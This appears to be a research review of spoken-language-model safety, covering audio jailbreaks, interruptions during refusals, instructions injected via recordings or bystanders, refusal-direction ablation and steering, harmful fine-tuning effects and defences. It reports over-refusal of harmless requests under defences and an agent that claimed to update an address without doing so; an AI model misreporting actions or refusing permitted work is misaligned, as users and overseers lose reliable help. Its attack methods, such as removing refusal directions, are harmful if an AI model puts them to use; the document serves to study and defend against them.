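The risk from computed noise depends on which model the product uses. If a company builds its phone assistant on an open model, an attacker can download the same model and prepare recordings at home, so the company should hire specialists to test for computed noise. If the model's weights are private, a small budget is better spent on testing ordinary noise and repeated attempts. In both cases, results for computed noise should go in a separate column, because averaging them with results for traffic noise would not give an accurate measure of either risk.

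### Speech during and after a refusal

Users of a full-duplex model can talk over a refusal. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) tested four open full-duplex models and found that speech during or after an answer made harmful answers much more common in some models and less common in others. A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer, because an interruption may just cut the answer short.

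A test of a full-duplex product must continue after the first refusal. For each request, the tester can compare three conversations: one where the user says nothing more, one where the user speaks after the refusal ends, and one where the user says the same words during the refusal. If both follow-ups raise the rate of unsafe responses equally, the words cause the increase. If speaking during the refusal raises it more, the timing also contributes.

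Only the follow-up after a refusal has a close written equivalent, since a user can type a second message but can't type into the middle of an answer that the model is still reading aloud. Researchers should therefore measure the safety gap between text and speech by comparing spoken and typed follow-ups, and report interruptions separately as a risk of speech alone.

Timing is hard to reproduce on a live service because the model's reply time varies. A sound played one second after the request may fall in silence on one run and during the model's reply on the next. Ray and colleagues addressed this by dividing each simulated call into 200-millisecond steps and scheduling noise and dropouts in advance. Testers who can't control a service this closely should record both sides of the call and note whether the voices overlapped.

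The judge should receive everything the model said, including what it said before the interruption. Otherwise a model that gives half a dangerous answer and then stops could pass. Testers should also try accidental interruptions, such as coughs and murmurs of "mm-hmm", with both harmful and harmless requests, because dropping a refusal when someone coughs is a different fault from abandoning a harmless answer.

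### Instructions from someone else

A voice assistant can also hear people who aren't its user. An instruction may come from a television, a voicemail, a passer-by or a recording the user has asked it to summarise. Researchers use the term "audio injection" for adding sound to a model's input to change what the model does.

Hou and colleagues studied this in five models and published the results at the EMNLP conference in 2025. In one of their four attack scenarios, a user typed a question about a recording that contained a second, spoken question. The table shows how often each model kept to the user's question, first without and then with a system prompt telling it to ignore competing speech.

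| Kept to the user's question (%) | No special instruction | Told to ignore competing speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10 | 32 |
| SALMONN | 48 | 75 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 92 | 98 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94 | 96 |

GPT-4o-Audio almost always answered the question in the recording. Both questions were harmless and about the same subject, and a user who uploads a recording of a question may well want it answered. The result shows that the model treats speech in a recording as a request, but it doesn't show that the model would obey a dangerous one. In another part of the study, the team added sexist statements to recordings, and GPT-4o-Audio's answers hardly changed.

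Tests with background sounds were similarly hard to interpret. The team asked models where a conversation was taking place, then added sounds such as a flushing toilet. A model failed if it changed its answer from "office" to "bathroom", although that is a sensible conclusion from the sound. As with features of a voice, testers need to decide in advance which sounds should influence an answer.

Hou and colleagues also found that models that are better at following instructions tend to resist injected instructions less, while models with stronger safety training tend to resist them more. Five models are too few to establish either pattern, but the team then trained open models to improve each ability and reported matching results, which is better evidence. An upgrade that improves instruction following could therefore make an assistant more likely to follow instructions spoken on a television,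 so testers should repeat these tests after each upgrade.

Commercial agents often fail to ignore sounds that need no response. Ray and colleagues tested agents with murmurs of agreement, coughs, and remarks such as "hold on" that the caller made to someone else. Averaged over the three, OpenAI's agent correctly ignored them 6% of the time, Google's 54% and xAI's 57%. Google's agent also failed to respond to nearly a third of the turns that did need a response, so it may have ignored some of the sounds only because it often failed to respond at all. OpenAI's agent always responded when it should have. Measuring only one of these abilities would favour an agent that answered everything or one that answered nothing.

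### When the assistant can act

Obeying the wrong person matters more when an assistant can control other software, known as tools. It is annoying when a chatbot answers a question from the radio, but an assistant with tools could follow an order from the radio to send a message or spend the user's money, causing damage even if it never gives a harmful answer.

*VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether voice systems refuse spoken requests to use tools for fraud, cybercrime, harassment and other harms. It used 256 requests in English and 480 in Indian languages, all in synthetic voices. The systems included three end-to-end models and three cascades that used the speech recogniser Whisper.

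| Refusal of harmful tool requests (%) | English | Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B (end-to-end) | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 (end-to-end) | 7.5 | 15.3 |
| Kimi-Audio 7B (end-to-end) | 51.8 | 2.7 |
| Whisper and Qwen3 8B (cascade) | 56.0 | 46.5 |
| Whisper and Gemma 3 27B (cascade) | 59.6 | 38.2 |
| Whisper and Llama 3.3 70B (cascade) | 39.0 | 47.1 |

Every system refused less than 60% of the requests. The cascades did better on average, but they also used different language models, some of them much larger. Kimi-Audio and the cascade with Qwen3 are closer in size. They refused at similar rates in English, where the difference could be due to chance, but in the Indian languages the cascade refused 17 times as often.

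On ordinary English tasks, Qwen2.5-Omni produced a correctly formatted tool command less than 2% of the time, so it would probably have failed to carry out many of the harmful requests it didn't refuse. Its successors may not have that limitation. However, the models had help refusing, since every request included an instruction to refuse harmful tasks. When Jain and colleagues removed that instruction from a sample of requests, refusals by the cascades with Gemma and Llama fell to about a quarter of their previous level. Developers who write their own system prompts can't assume that the published rates apply to their systems.

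In all these requests, the harmful instruction came from the user. Hou and colleagues tested instructions from someone else, but their models had no tools. Few studies have tested a stranger's voice on an assistant that can take actions, the combination that most concerns the owner of a smart speaker.

A tester can safely check whether an assistant obeys other voices by using mock tools that record commands without carrying them out. While the user talks to the assistant, a second voice or a nearby loudspeaker gives a harmless, recognisable instruction, such as adding an item to a shopping list. The user should give the same instruction in a separate run to confirm that the assistant can follow it. Developers must also decide who counts as a user, since a family assistant may need to obey several people in the room.

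The score should depend on the recorded commands, because an agent's account of what it did is unreliable. In one call that Ray and colleagues reviewed, the agent said it had updated the customer's shipping address but had sent no command. It would be worse if an agent sent a command and didn't mention it.

### Coverage of a voice test

| Condition | Who could cause it | Strength of evidence | How to include it in a test |
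|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise, echo and poor phone lines** | Any caller, usually by accident | Moderate for noise on older open models, where effects differ in direction; weak for echo and compression | Add each condition to copies of the clean recordings, then combine them; make some real calls |
| **Changed speed** | Any speaker, or anyone with simple audio software | Moderate on older open models; little effect on GPT-4o-Audio | Use slower and faster copies of the same recordings, with a comprehension check for each |
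| **Many altered copies of a request** | Anyone willing to keep trying | Strong that repeated attempts succeed more often; weak that the alterations add to this | Allow equal numbers of altered, unaltered and typed attempts |
| **Computed noise** | A skilled attacker, usually with access to the model's weights | Strong on open models; weak on closed products and through loudspeakers | Hire specialists if the product uses an open model; report the results separately |
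| **Speech during or after a refusal** | Any user of a full-duplex model | Limited to four open models, with effects in both directions | Compare no follow-up, a later follow-up and an interruption; judge the whole answer |
| **Instructions inside a recording** | Whoever made or altered the recording | Moderate for harmless questions; weak for harmful instructions | Put a harmless instruction in a file that the user asks about; vary its position and volume |
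| **Another voice in the room or a broadcast** | A bystander, a caller on speakerphone or a broadcaster | Moderate that agents respond to irrelevant speech; weak that they obey harmful instructions | Play a second voice during a normal conversation; include remarks that the assistant should ignore |
| **Harmful requests to an assistant with tools** | The user; possibly anyone within earshot | Moderate for users' requests to open models; very weak for other people's | Use imitation tools and count commands, in every language the product supports |

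## Finding the cause inside the model

A matched test can show that a model answers spoken requests that it refuses in writing, but not why. If the model is open, researchers can look for the cause in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a request. They compare the activations for requests the model answered with those for requests it refused, then change the activations to see whether the model's responses change.

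### The refusal direction

To find a model's refusal direction, researchers choose a layer and record the activation at the end of each request, just before the answer begins. They average the activations for the requests that the model refused, do the same for the requests it answered, and subtract:

r = (mean activation for refused requests) − (mean activation for answered requests)

Some teams compare harmful requests with harmless ones, instead of refused requests with answered ones. The two comparisons are almost the same if the model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones.

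An invented model with two numbers per activation is enough to show the method, though real activations are much longer (4,096 numbers in Qwen2-Audio). Suppose the requests it refuses have activations (4, 6) and (6, 6), which average (5, 6), and the requests it answers have (1, 2) and (3, 2), which average (2, 2). The refusal direction is (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8).

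A request's position along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The refused requests average 7.8 and the answered ones 2.8. Suppose the model refuses anything above the midpoint, 5.3. A harmful request in writing with activation (5, 6) is at 7.8, so the model refuses it. If the same request in speech has activation (4, 3), it is at 4.8, so the model answers it, even though it is further towards refusal than the average harmless request.

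Researchers can then add (0.6, 0.8) to the spoken request's activation, which raises its position to 5.8, and the model refuses. They can also remove the direction, which sets every request's position to zero. Both averages, (5, 6) and (2, 2), then become (0.32, −0.24), so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the two groups apart.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried both interventions on 13 open text models. When they removed the direction, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. These results are stronger evidence that the direction causes refusals than a correlation between activations and refusals would be. They also show how easily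 an attacker with a model's weights can disable its refusals.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although steering along any of them had similar effects. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a separate direction for harmfulness. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction can make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering it along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its assessment of harm. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

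### Removing the direction layer by layer

A voice model built on a text model could refuse a spoken request because of something its audio components detect or because of what the text model learned from writing. Foo and Lee tested these possibilities on five open models in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (September 2026).

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful requests from public collections and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with one about how security teams contain it. One synthetic voice read all the requests. For four of the models, they calculated the directions from some categories of harm and tested them on others.

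They measured each model's refusal margin, which compares the probabilities of different opening words:

refusal margin = log(probability of openings such as "Sorry") − log(probability of openings such as "Sure")

Qwen2.5-Omni's margin on harmful speech averaged 6.85. At that margin, a refusal opening is about 940 times as likely as a compliant one. The table shows how much the margin changed when Foo and Lee removed the direction at different points in Qwen2.5-Omni, whose language model has 28 layers.

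| Where they removed the direction | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| Projector (between audio encoder and language model) | −0.01 |
| Projector, 16 directions at once | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the refusal direction at layer 16 left an average margin of −0.25, slightly in favour of complying. Removing a random direction changed the margin by no more than 0.02. When Foo and Lee restored each request's original position along the refusal direction, 95% of the lost margin returned. Refusals of speech thus depend heavily on the middle and later layers of the language model.

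The audio components still matter, because silencing the encoder lowered the margin by 4.7. Foo and Lee ruled out only the directions they tested at the projector, so a more complicated pattern there could still contribute.

Text and speech seem to share much of the mechanism. Foo and Lee calculated a second direction at layer 16 from the same requests in writing. Removing it while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the direction calculated from speech. The reverse test, removing the speech direction while the model processed written requests, gave 73%. When they reworded the spoken requests, the effect was still 75% as large, so shared wording alone doesn't explain the transfer. But every recording was synthetic speech generated from written text, and the model may have formed something like an internal transcript. The result may not hold for cues that exist only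 in sound, such as a frightened voice.

The size of the effect is less certain than its location. The harmful requests were natural commands and the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction may partly reflect a difference in wording. When the harmless questions were worded naturally, the change at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79, still far larger than the −0.03 at layer 8.

The other four models also depended most on their middle or later language-model layers, but a lower margin did not always produce a harmful answer.

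| Model | Harmful speech refused (%) | Refusal margin | Change at one sensitive layer | Refusals that became harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68 | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24 |
| Ultravox | 83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0 |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio started with higher margins, so a similar reduction probably still left them favouring refusal. The margins and the changes come from separate runs, so subtracting the changes from the margins gives only a rough estimate of the remaining margin.

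The study explains how spoken refusals work in models that have them. Foo and Lee excluded LLaMA-Omni, which had the largest text-speech safety gap in *JALMBench*, because it refused almost nothing. Their results therefore don't show what caused that gap.

### Steering with directions from speech and from text

If refusals depend on a direction, adding that direction while a model answers might strengthen a weak refusal. Researchers call this steering. In *SARSteer* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lin, Li and colleagues tried steering with directions calculated from speech and from text.

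They made two directions from speech. One was the average activation for harmless requests minus the average for harmful requests. The other compared harmful requests the model had refused with ones it had answered. For the text direction, they added a typed sentence, "I cannot assist with that," to the unchanged recordings and subtracted the average activation without the sentence from the average with it. To limit over-refusal, they removed the parts of this direction that coincided with the main patterns in the model's activations for harmless requests.

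The table gives attack success rates on 250 harmful spoken requests that they had not used to calculate the directions.

| Attack success rate (%) | No steering | Speech: harmless minus harmful | Speech: refused minus answered | Text direction (SARSteer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
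| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |

The text direction made all five models safer, with the largest improvement in Qwen2-Audio. The speech directions usually made them less safe. Lin and colleagues conclude that activations from speech are unsuitable for steering.

That conclusion is too strong. "Harmless minus harmful" points the opposite way from the usual refusal direction. Adding it makes a harmful request look more harmless to the model, so we would expect more unsafe answers based on the work on text models. "Refused minus answered" points the usual way and is the fairer test. It failed on four models but did better than the text direction on Voxtral-Mini. Foo and Lee also raised Qwen2.5-Omni's refusal margin on harmless speech by 7.24 with a direction calculated from speech. They compared harmful with harmless requests and intervened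 at a single layer, so the two studies' results may differ because of how each team built and applied its direction.

Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in how models represent speech and text. On centred kernel alignment, a similarity scale from 0 to 1, harmful and harmless requests scored 0.67 in writing and 0.06 in speech. But this measure subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, and steering uses the difference between those averages. The scores show that the model arranges the two groups differently in speech, but they don't show that steering along a direction between them would fail.

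The cost in over-refusal is also disputed. With SARSteer, the three newest models refused between 0.8% and 1.6% of harmless requests, at most 0.8 points more than before. For Qwen2-Audio, the team reports a balanced refusal rate:

balanced refusal rate = (share of harmful requests refused + share of harmless requests answered) ÷ 2

Steering raised the balanced rate from 70% to 80%. Without steering, the model refused 62.0% of harmful requests and 21.6% of harmless ones. A balanced rate of 80% means the two refusal rates differ by about 60 points, so the steered model could be refusing as many as 40% of harmless requests.

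In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) retested SARSteer on Qwen2-Audio with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. SARSteer raised the refusal rate on these questions from 36.8% to 78.4%. On three sets of jailbreaks, it reduced the rate of unsafe answers from 12.6% to 4.4%, from 16.7% to 6.1% and from 42.5% to 26.9%. The two teams used different harmless questions and calculated the steering direction from different data, so both results can be correct. The retest is a reason to check any steered model on harmless requests that its developer didn't choose.

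*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) found that both safe and unsafe images shifted a model's activations towards refusal, which suggests one source of over-refusal. At one layer of Gemma 3, steering made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images. Subtracting the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images largely removed the shift. Recordings with no meaningful content might serve the same purpose for speech, but the study didn't include audio.

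### When training on harmless audio weakens refusals

Companies usually adapt an open voice model to their business by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. In April 2026, *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when every example is harmless.

The team fine-tuned Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, mainly on factual questions spoken by native speakers in 11 English accents. They kept the audio encoder fixed and trained small additions to the language model's weights. They then gave the models harmful requests spoken in a synthetic voice.

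They repeated the training of Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni with transcripts of the same questions. The table shows the results when they used the quarter of the questions closest in meaning to harmful requests.

| Unsafe answers to 520 spoken requests (%) | Before fine-tuning | After training on audio | After training on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.4 |

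Training Audio Flamingo 3 on audio made it less safe, while training it on the same words as text made it slightly safer. Both kinds of training made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and text had the larger effect.

The team looked for an explanation in how each model connects its encoder to its language model. Audio Flamingo 3 passes the encoder's output through a two-layer projector, which the team argues compresses speech into a region far from the one where the model learned to refuse text. Training on audio changes the model's behaviour in that region, where refusals are weakest, while training on text does not affect those refusals. Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output to the language model with little change, so speech and text overlap. Either kind of training can then disturb the same refusals, and training on text does so more directly.

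The activations fit this account well for Audio Flamingo 3. At layer 26, the average position of harmful requests along the refusal direction was about 186 before fine-tuning. Training on a quarter of the questions as audio reduced it to 34. Training on three quarters as audio reduced it to 8, and the unsafe rate reached 32.1%. Training on a quarter of the questions as text left the average position almost unchanged.

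The evidence for Qwen2.5-Omni is much weaker. Before fine-tuning, it answered only one of the 520 requests, so its refusal direction compares the average of 519 refusals with a single answer. The average position along this direction fell from about 310 to 37 after audio training and 42 after text training. These values are nearly equal, so they don't explain why text training did more damage. The models also differed in their training settings, including the learning rate, so the projector may not be the only cause of the contrast between them.

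A company can't find the risky training examples by reading them. In one encoder's representation, a question about when the polio vaccine was developed was among the closest to a harmful request about hacking a corporate network. The amount of training data doesn't reliably predict the risk either. Kimi-Audio gave unsafe answers to 4.6% of requests before fine-tuning, 2.9% after training on a random half of the questions and 32.7% after training on a random three quarters. After training on the quarter closest in meaning to harmful requests, the rate was 87.1%.

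Ordinary quality checks may also miss the damage. On a general reasoning test, the fine-tuned models scored between 5.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than before. A company should therefore run a full matched test, with both written and spoken requests, before and after fine-tuning, even if it trained only on transcripts. The written requests are necessary because the study measured only spoken ones, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning widened the safety gap between text and speech or weakened refusals in both.

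The team tried two remedies. Fine-tuning on the examples furthest in meaning from harmful requests made Audio Flamingo 3 safer than before, but Qwen2.5-Omni's unsafe rate still rose, to as much as 9.6%. A written system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought the unsafe rate on the 520 requests below 1% for the worst-affected version of each model. The prompt's success suggests that fine-tuning had left the ability to refuse in place but stopped speech from triggering it. The team doesn't report how many harmless requests the models refused with this prompt.

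### Three possible causes of a gap

A model might answer a harmful spoken request because it misunderstood the words, because speech never activates its refusals, or because speech activates them too weakly.

Misunderstanding is the least likely cause of an unsafe answer, because it usually hides a safety gap between speech and text. It could create a gap only if the model understood the subject of a request but missed the part that made it harmful. The conditional attack success rate that Pan and colleagues use excludes many such cases.

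Liao and colleagues studied what happened inside six audio models during successful jailbreaks. In the middle and later layers, a simple classifier could distinguish these requests from harmless ones, while the probability that the response would open with a refusal stayed near zero. They conclude that the models retained information about the risk but did not act on it. However, the classifier may have learned a difference other than risk, because the harmful recordings came from jailbreak benchmarks and the harmless ones apparently did not. Foo and Lee's results are another reason for caution. Harmful and harmless requests were almost perfectly distinguishable at layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, but removing the direction that separated them there hardly affected refusals.

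Speech can activate refusals in at least one model, Qwen2.5-Omni, which refused all the harmful speech in Foo and Lee's sample and used largely the same direction as for text. Speech may never activate refusals in LLaMA-Omni, whose activations for harmful and harmless speech formed a single cluster in *JALMBench*.

Weak activation is the best-supported explanation for partial gaps. It fits Audio Flamingo 3 after audio training; Qian and Li also found that emotional speech moved Qwen2-Audio away from refusal. It is also compatible with Chen and colleagues' argument that a closer match between speech and text carries over both refusals and weaknesses.

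The most direct evidence comes from images. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the same harmful requests in text, with and without a picture. Adding the picture lowered the refusal rate by an average of 31.6 points. Most of the activations for requests with a picture fell on the answering side of the boundary that separated refusals from answers in text. When the team moved activations to the refusal side, the models refused even harmless requests, so the refusal mechanism still worked. Misunderstanding explained little of the drop, since 83% to 98% of the unrefused answers at least partly addressed the harmful request.

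A similar experiment on speech should use requests that a model refuses as text but answers as speech, along with harmless requests spoken in the same voice. Each explanation predicts a different pattern.

| Cause of the unsafe answers | Can the model describe the request correctly? | Position of harmful speech along the refusal direction | Effect of a small push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
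| **Misunderstanding** | No, or it leaves out the harmful part | About the same as harmless speech | No selective increase in refusals of harmful speech |
| **Speech never activates refusals** | Yes | About the same as harmless speech | No selective increase in refusals of harmful speech |
| **Speech activates refusals too weakly** | Yes | Between harmless speech and harmful text | Refusals of harmful speech return first |

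In the invented two-number model, harmful speech was at 4.8, harmless requests averaged 2.8, and the model refused above 5.3. A push of 1 makes the model refuse the harmful speech and still answer a typical harmless request, which is the pattern for weak activation. If the harmful speech had also been at 2.8, no push could have separated it from a typical harmless request.

Researchers should calculate the direction from text and test it at layers where removing it changes the answers. They should also examine requests individually, since the same model can misunderstand some and refuse others too weakly. Foo and Lee came closest to this design, but they did not select requests that the model refused in writing and answered in speech.

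Outsiders can't run this experiment on closed models such as GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live, because they can't read or change the activations. They can check whether the model understood a request and compare its spoken and written answers, which may rule out misunderstanding as the cause. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a picture lowered refusal rates by 26 points in GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points in Gemini 3 Flash, but they couldn't look for the cause inside either model.

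Only the developer can measure where spoken requests fall along a closed model's refusal direction. A result from an open model can't replace that measurement, since Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni responded differently to the same training even though both use language models from the Qwen2.5 family. A buyer can ask the developer for the measurement, but the matched test is still the evidence of how the product behaves.

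## Defences and what they cost

Developers can add protection to a voice model at several points between the user's microphone and the loudspeaker. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) separates changes to the model from filters that check or clean the input before it reaches the language model. Nearly every defence has a drawback. It may make the model refuse more harmless requests, reply more slowly or understand speech less well.

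### Cleaning the sound

Cleaning a recording before the model processes it defends mainly against noise that an attacker has computed for a particular model. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) used such noise to attack Qwen2-Audio with 246 harmful questions, each spoken in three synthetic voices. The attack succeeded 79.5% of the time, but less than 1% of the time after ordinary noise-reduction software had cleaned the recordings. They also tried an older defence, which adds random white noise to disrupt the attacker's pattern. Both defences made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

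| Qwen2-Audio | Word error rate, clear speech (%) | Word error rate, harder speech (%) | Usefulness of answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.64 | 5.25 | 6.77 |
| Noise reduction | 3.40 | 6.80 | 6.28 |
| White noise, weakest setting | 7.25 | 21.30 | 5.96 |
| White noise, strongest setting | 27.88 | 58.10 | 5.25 |
| Activation patching, 5% of neurons | 3.15 | 5.89 | 6.80 |

Activation patching, the team's own method, did the least damage. It compares the model's activations for a recording with those for a cleaned copy, then replaces the values that the noise affects most. It stopped up to 99% of attacks but tripled the computation needed for each request.

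These results probably overstate how well activation patching works. In the safety test, the team took the replacement values from the original recording without the attacker's noise, which a real defender wouldn't have. They used noise-reduced copies only when testing ordinary tasks. The attacker's noise also targeted the undefended model, and someone who knew about the defence might design noise that still works against it.

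Cleaning the audio can't stop a harmful request spoken in a clear voice, because there is no noise to remove. It could also remove sounds that should affect the answer, such as a child's voice in the background.

In *ALMGuard*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) added sound instead of removing it. They looked for one fixed change to the audio that would trigger a model's existing safety behaviour. The change affects only selected frequency bands, to avoid interfering with the words.

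### Guard models that listen and guard models that read

A guard model can check either the audio of a request or its transcript. Checking the transcript lets a developer reuse a filter built for text, but that filter can't detect a gunshot or a child's voice, and one transcription error can hide a harmful word.

Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, combined both approaches. One part of their guard scores the sound for risky voices and noises. The other transcribes the speech and scores the text for 15 kinds of harm. The developer then writes rules such as:

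block if (voice score ≥ threshold) and (content score ≥ threshold)

With both thresholds at 0.5, a clip that scores 0.8 for a public figure's voice and 0.6 for misinformation triggers this rule. The same words in an unknown voice would pass unless another rule covered them.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general voice models that they instructed to act as guards. Averaged over seven test sets, AudioGuard was right 87.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for Gemini 3 and 67.2% for GPT-Audio. A result counted as right only if the guard identified both the risky voice or sound and the type of content.

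Much of AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 comes from recognising voices. On the AudioGuard team's own speech test, AudioGuard scored 83.2% and Gemini 3 scored 35.7%. When the team scored only whether each guard correctly judged the words as safe or unsafe, AudioGuard scored 93.6% and Gemini 3 scored 93.4%. A company that only needs to check what callers ask for would therefore gain little accuracy on that test by choosing AudioGuard.

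AudioGuard took 1.4 seconds per clip, compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3, although the team ran AudioGuard on its own hardware and reached Gemini 3 over the internet. Gemini 4 Live starts its spoken replies after 0.39 seconds, so waiting another 1.4 seconds for AudioGuard would make the silence before each reply more than four times as long.

The thresholds also need careful setting. AudioGuard's accuracy on the team's own three test sets was 86.6% with every threshold at 0.5, but 35.8% at 0.1 and 40.4% at 0.9. Background noise and overlapping sounds lowered its accuracy on the speech test slightly, from 83.2% to 79.3%. Language had a larger effect. A version of the text filter trained only in English had an F1 score of 0.86 in English, but its scores in 16 other languages ranged from 0.56 in Hindi to 0.69 in French.

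### A guard and a defensive prompt on ten open models

Kang and colleagues measured how well guards classify recordings, which doesn't show how much safer a complete system becomes. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues measured this for two defences on the same ten open models. The first was VoiceShield, a guard model that classifies the audio of a request. If it blocks the request, the user gets a fixed refusal and the main model never runs. The second was a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse dangerous requests but answer harmless questions about sensitive subjects normally.

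The team used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench, all in synthetic speech. The table gives averages over the ten models.

| | No defence (%) | VoiceShield (%) | Defensive prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Text-style jailbreaks read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Requests recast as role-play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Requests placed among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
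| Up to 20 changes of voice, delivery and language | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Up to 20 changes to the sound | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| **Average attack success rate** | **24.5** | **16.5** | **6.4** |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1** | **30.7** | **46.1** |

The average attack success rate includes plain requests. Without them, it is 28.0% with no defence, 19.0% with VoiceShield and 7.7% with the prompt.

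VoiceShield stopped almost all of the read-aloud jailbreaks, which state the harmful request openly, but prevented only about four in ten of the unsafe answers to plain requests. It may therefore respond more to the typical wording of a jailbreak than to the harmful subject.

The guard did almost nothing against repeated attempts in different voices. Those attempts used recordings in ten languages, so language as well as voice may explain the failure, but the guard also did little against English recordings with altered sound. When a guard checks each recording separately, a persistent user gets a new chance with every attempt.

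The defensive prompt did better against everything except the read-aloud jailbreaks, but it made the models refuse nearly half of the harmless requests. Lin and colleagues also found that defensive prompts cause over-refusal of harmless speech. JailbreakBench's harmless requests deliberately resemble its harmful ones, so the refusal rate would probably be much lower in everyday use. It might be closer to the benchmark rate at a pharmacy or on a legal advice line, where ordinary questions often sound dangerous.

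The drawbacks also varied widely between models. With the prompt, MiDashengLM's average attack success rate fell from 32.0% to 10.7%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 5% to 14%. Voxtral Small's attack success rate fell from 54.0% to 17.2%, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 51%. The prompt also seemed to make Voxtral Small more vulnerable to harmful requests placed among harmless tasks. These attacks succeeded 50 times out of 100 with the prompt, compared with 39 without it. Some of that rise could be chance, but because the prompt can affect models so differently, a developer can't rely on an average from other models.

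VoiceShield took 0.136 seconds to check a request, and it saved time when it blocked one because the main model didn't have to answer. For requests that all ten models refused, the average total time was 2.8 seconds with no defence, 2.0 with VoiceShield and 2.4 with the prompt. For requests that all ten answered, it was 6.3, 6.6 and 4.5 seconds respectively. These totals include up to a second for judging the answer, which a product wouldn't need to do. Each average also covers a different set of requests. With the prompt, all ten models answered only two of the 200, so the 4.5 seconds isn't evidence that a prompt speeds up useful answers.

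Feng and colleagues point out that they didn't test commercial or full-duplex products, natural recordings or attacks designed to defeat these defences. The delays they measured depend on their hardware. Their automatic judge agreed well with human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 for unsafe answers and 0.81 for refusals (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But for harmless requests it recorded only whether the model refused, so unhelpful answers didn't count against a defence. They also didn't test the guard and the prompt together, which might block more attacks but also wrongly refuse more harmless requests.

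### Safety training on audio

Training a model on spoken examples can strengthen its refusals without adding a separate check that delays the reply. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on varied voices so that its behaviour wouldn't depend on the speaker, but published no safety scores from before and after that training.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, trained voice models by adjusting their internal representations. They reported that this improved safety and raised over-refusal by only 0.88% on average. In September 2026, Liao and colleagues tested this method and several others on Qwen2-Audio and got a much less favourable result. They used three collections of spoken jailbreaks, including multi-speaker dialogues from SACRED-Bench.

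| Qwen2-Audio | AJailBench, unsafe (%) | JALMBench, unsafe (%) | SACRED-Bench, unsafe (%) | Change in refusals of harmless questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12.6 | 16.7 | 42.5 | – |
| ALMGuard | 13.1 | 22.7 | 43.6 | +12.0 |
| Transcribing the request first | 12.2 | 31.1 | 3.2 | +1.4 |
| Defensive prompt | 9.7 | 27.0 | 33.9 | +12.0 |
| Training by Yang and colleagues | 11.6 | 26.3 | 38.7 | +11.3 |
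| AEGIS | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | +5.3 |

Four of the five defences raised the unsafe rate on the JALMBench recordings. Transcribing the request first worked well on the dialogues but nearly doubled the unsafe rate on JALMBench, so turning a product into a cascade doesn't necessarily make it safer. Liao and colleagues don't explain these increases. They developed AEGIS themselves. They also retrained the methods of Yang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues on their own data, so the original developers might have got better results from those two methods.

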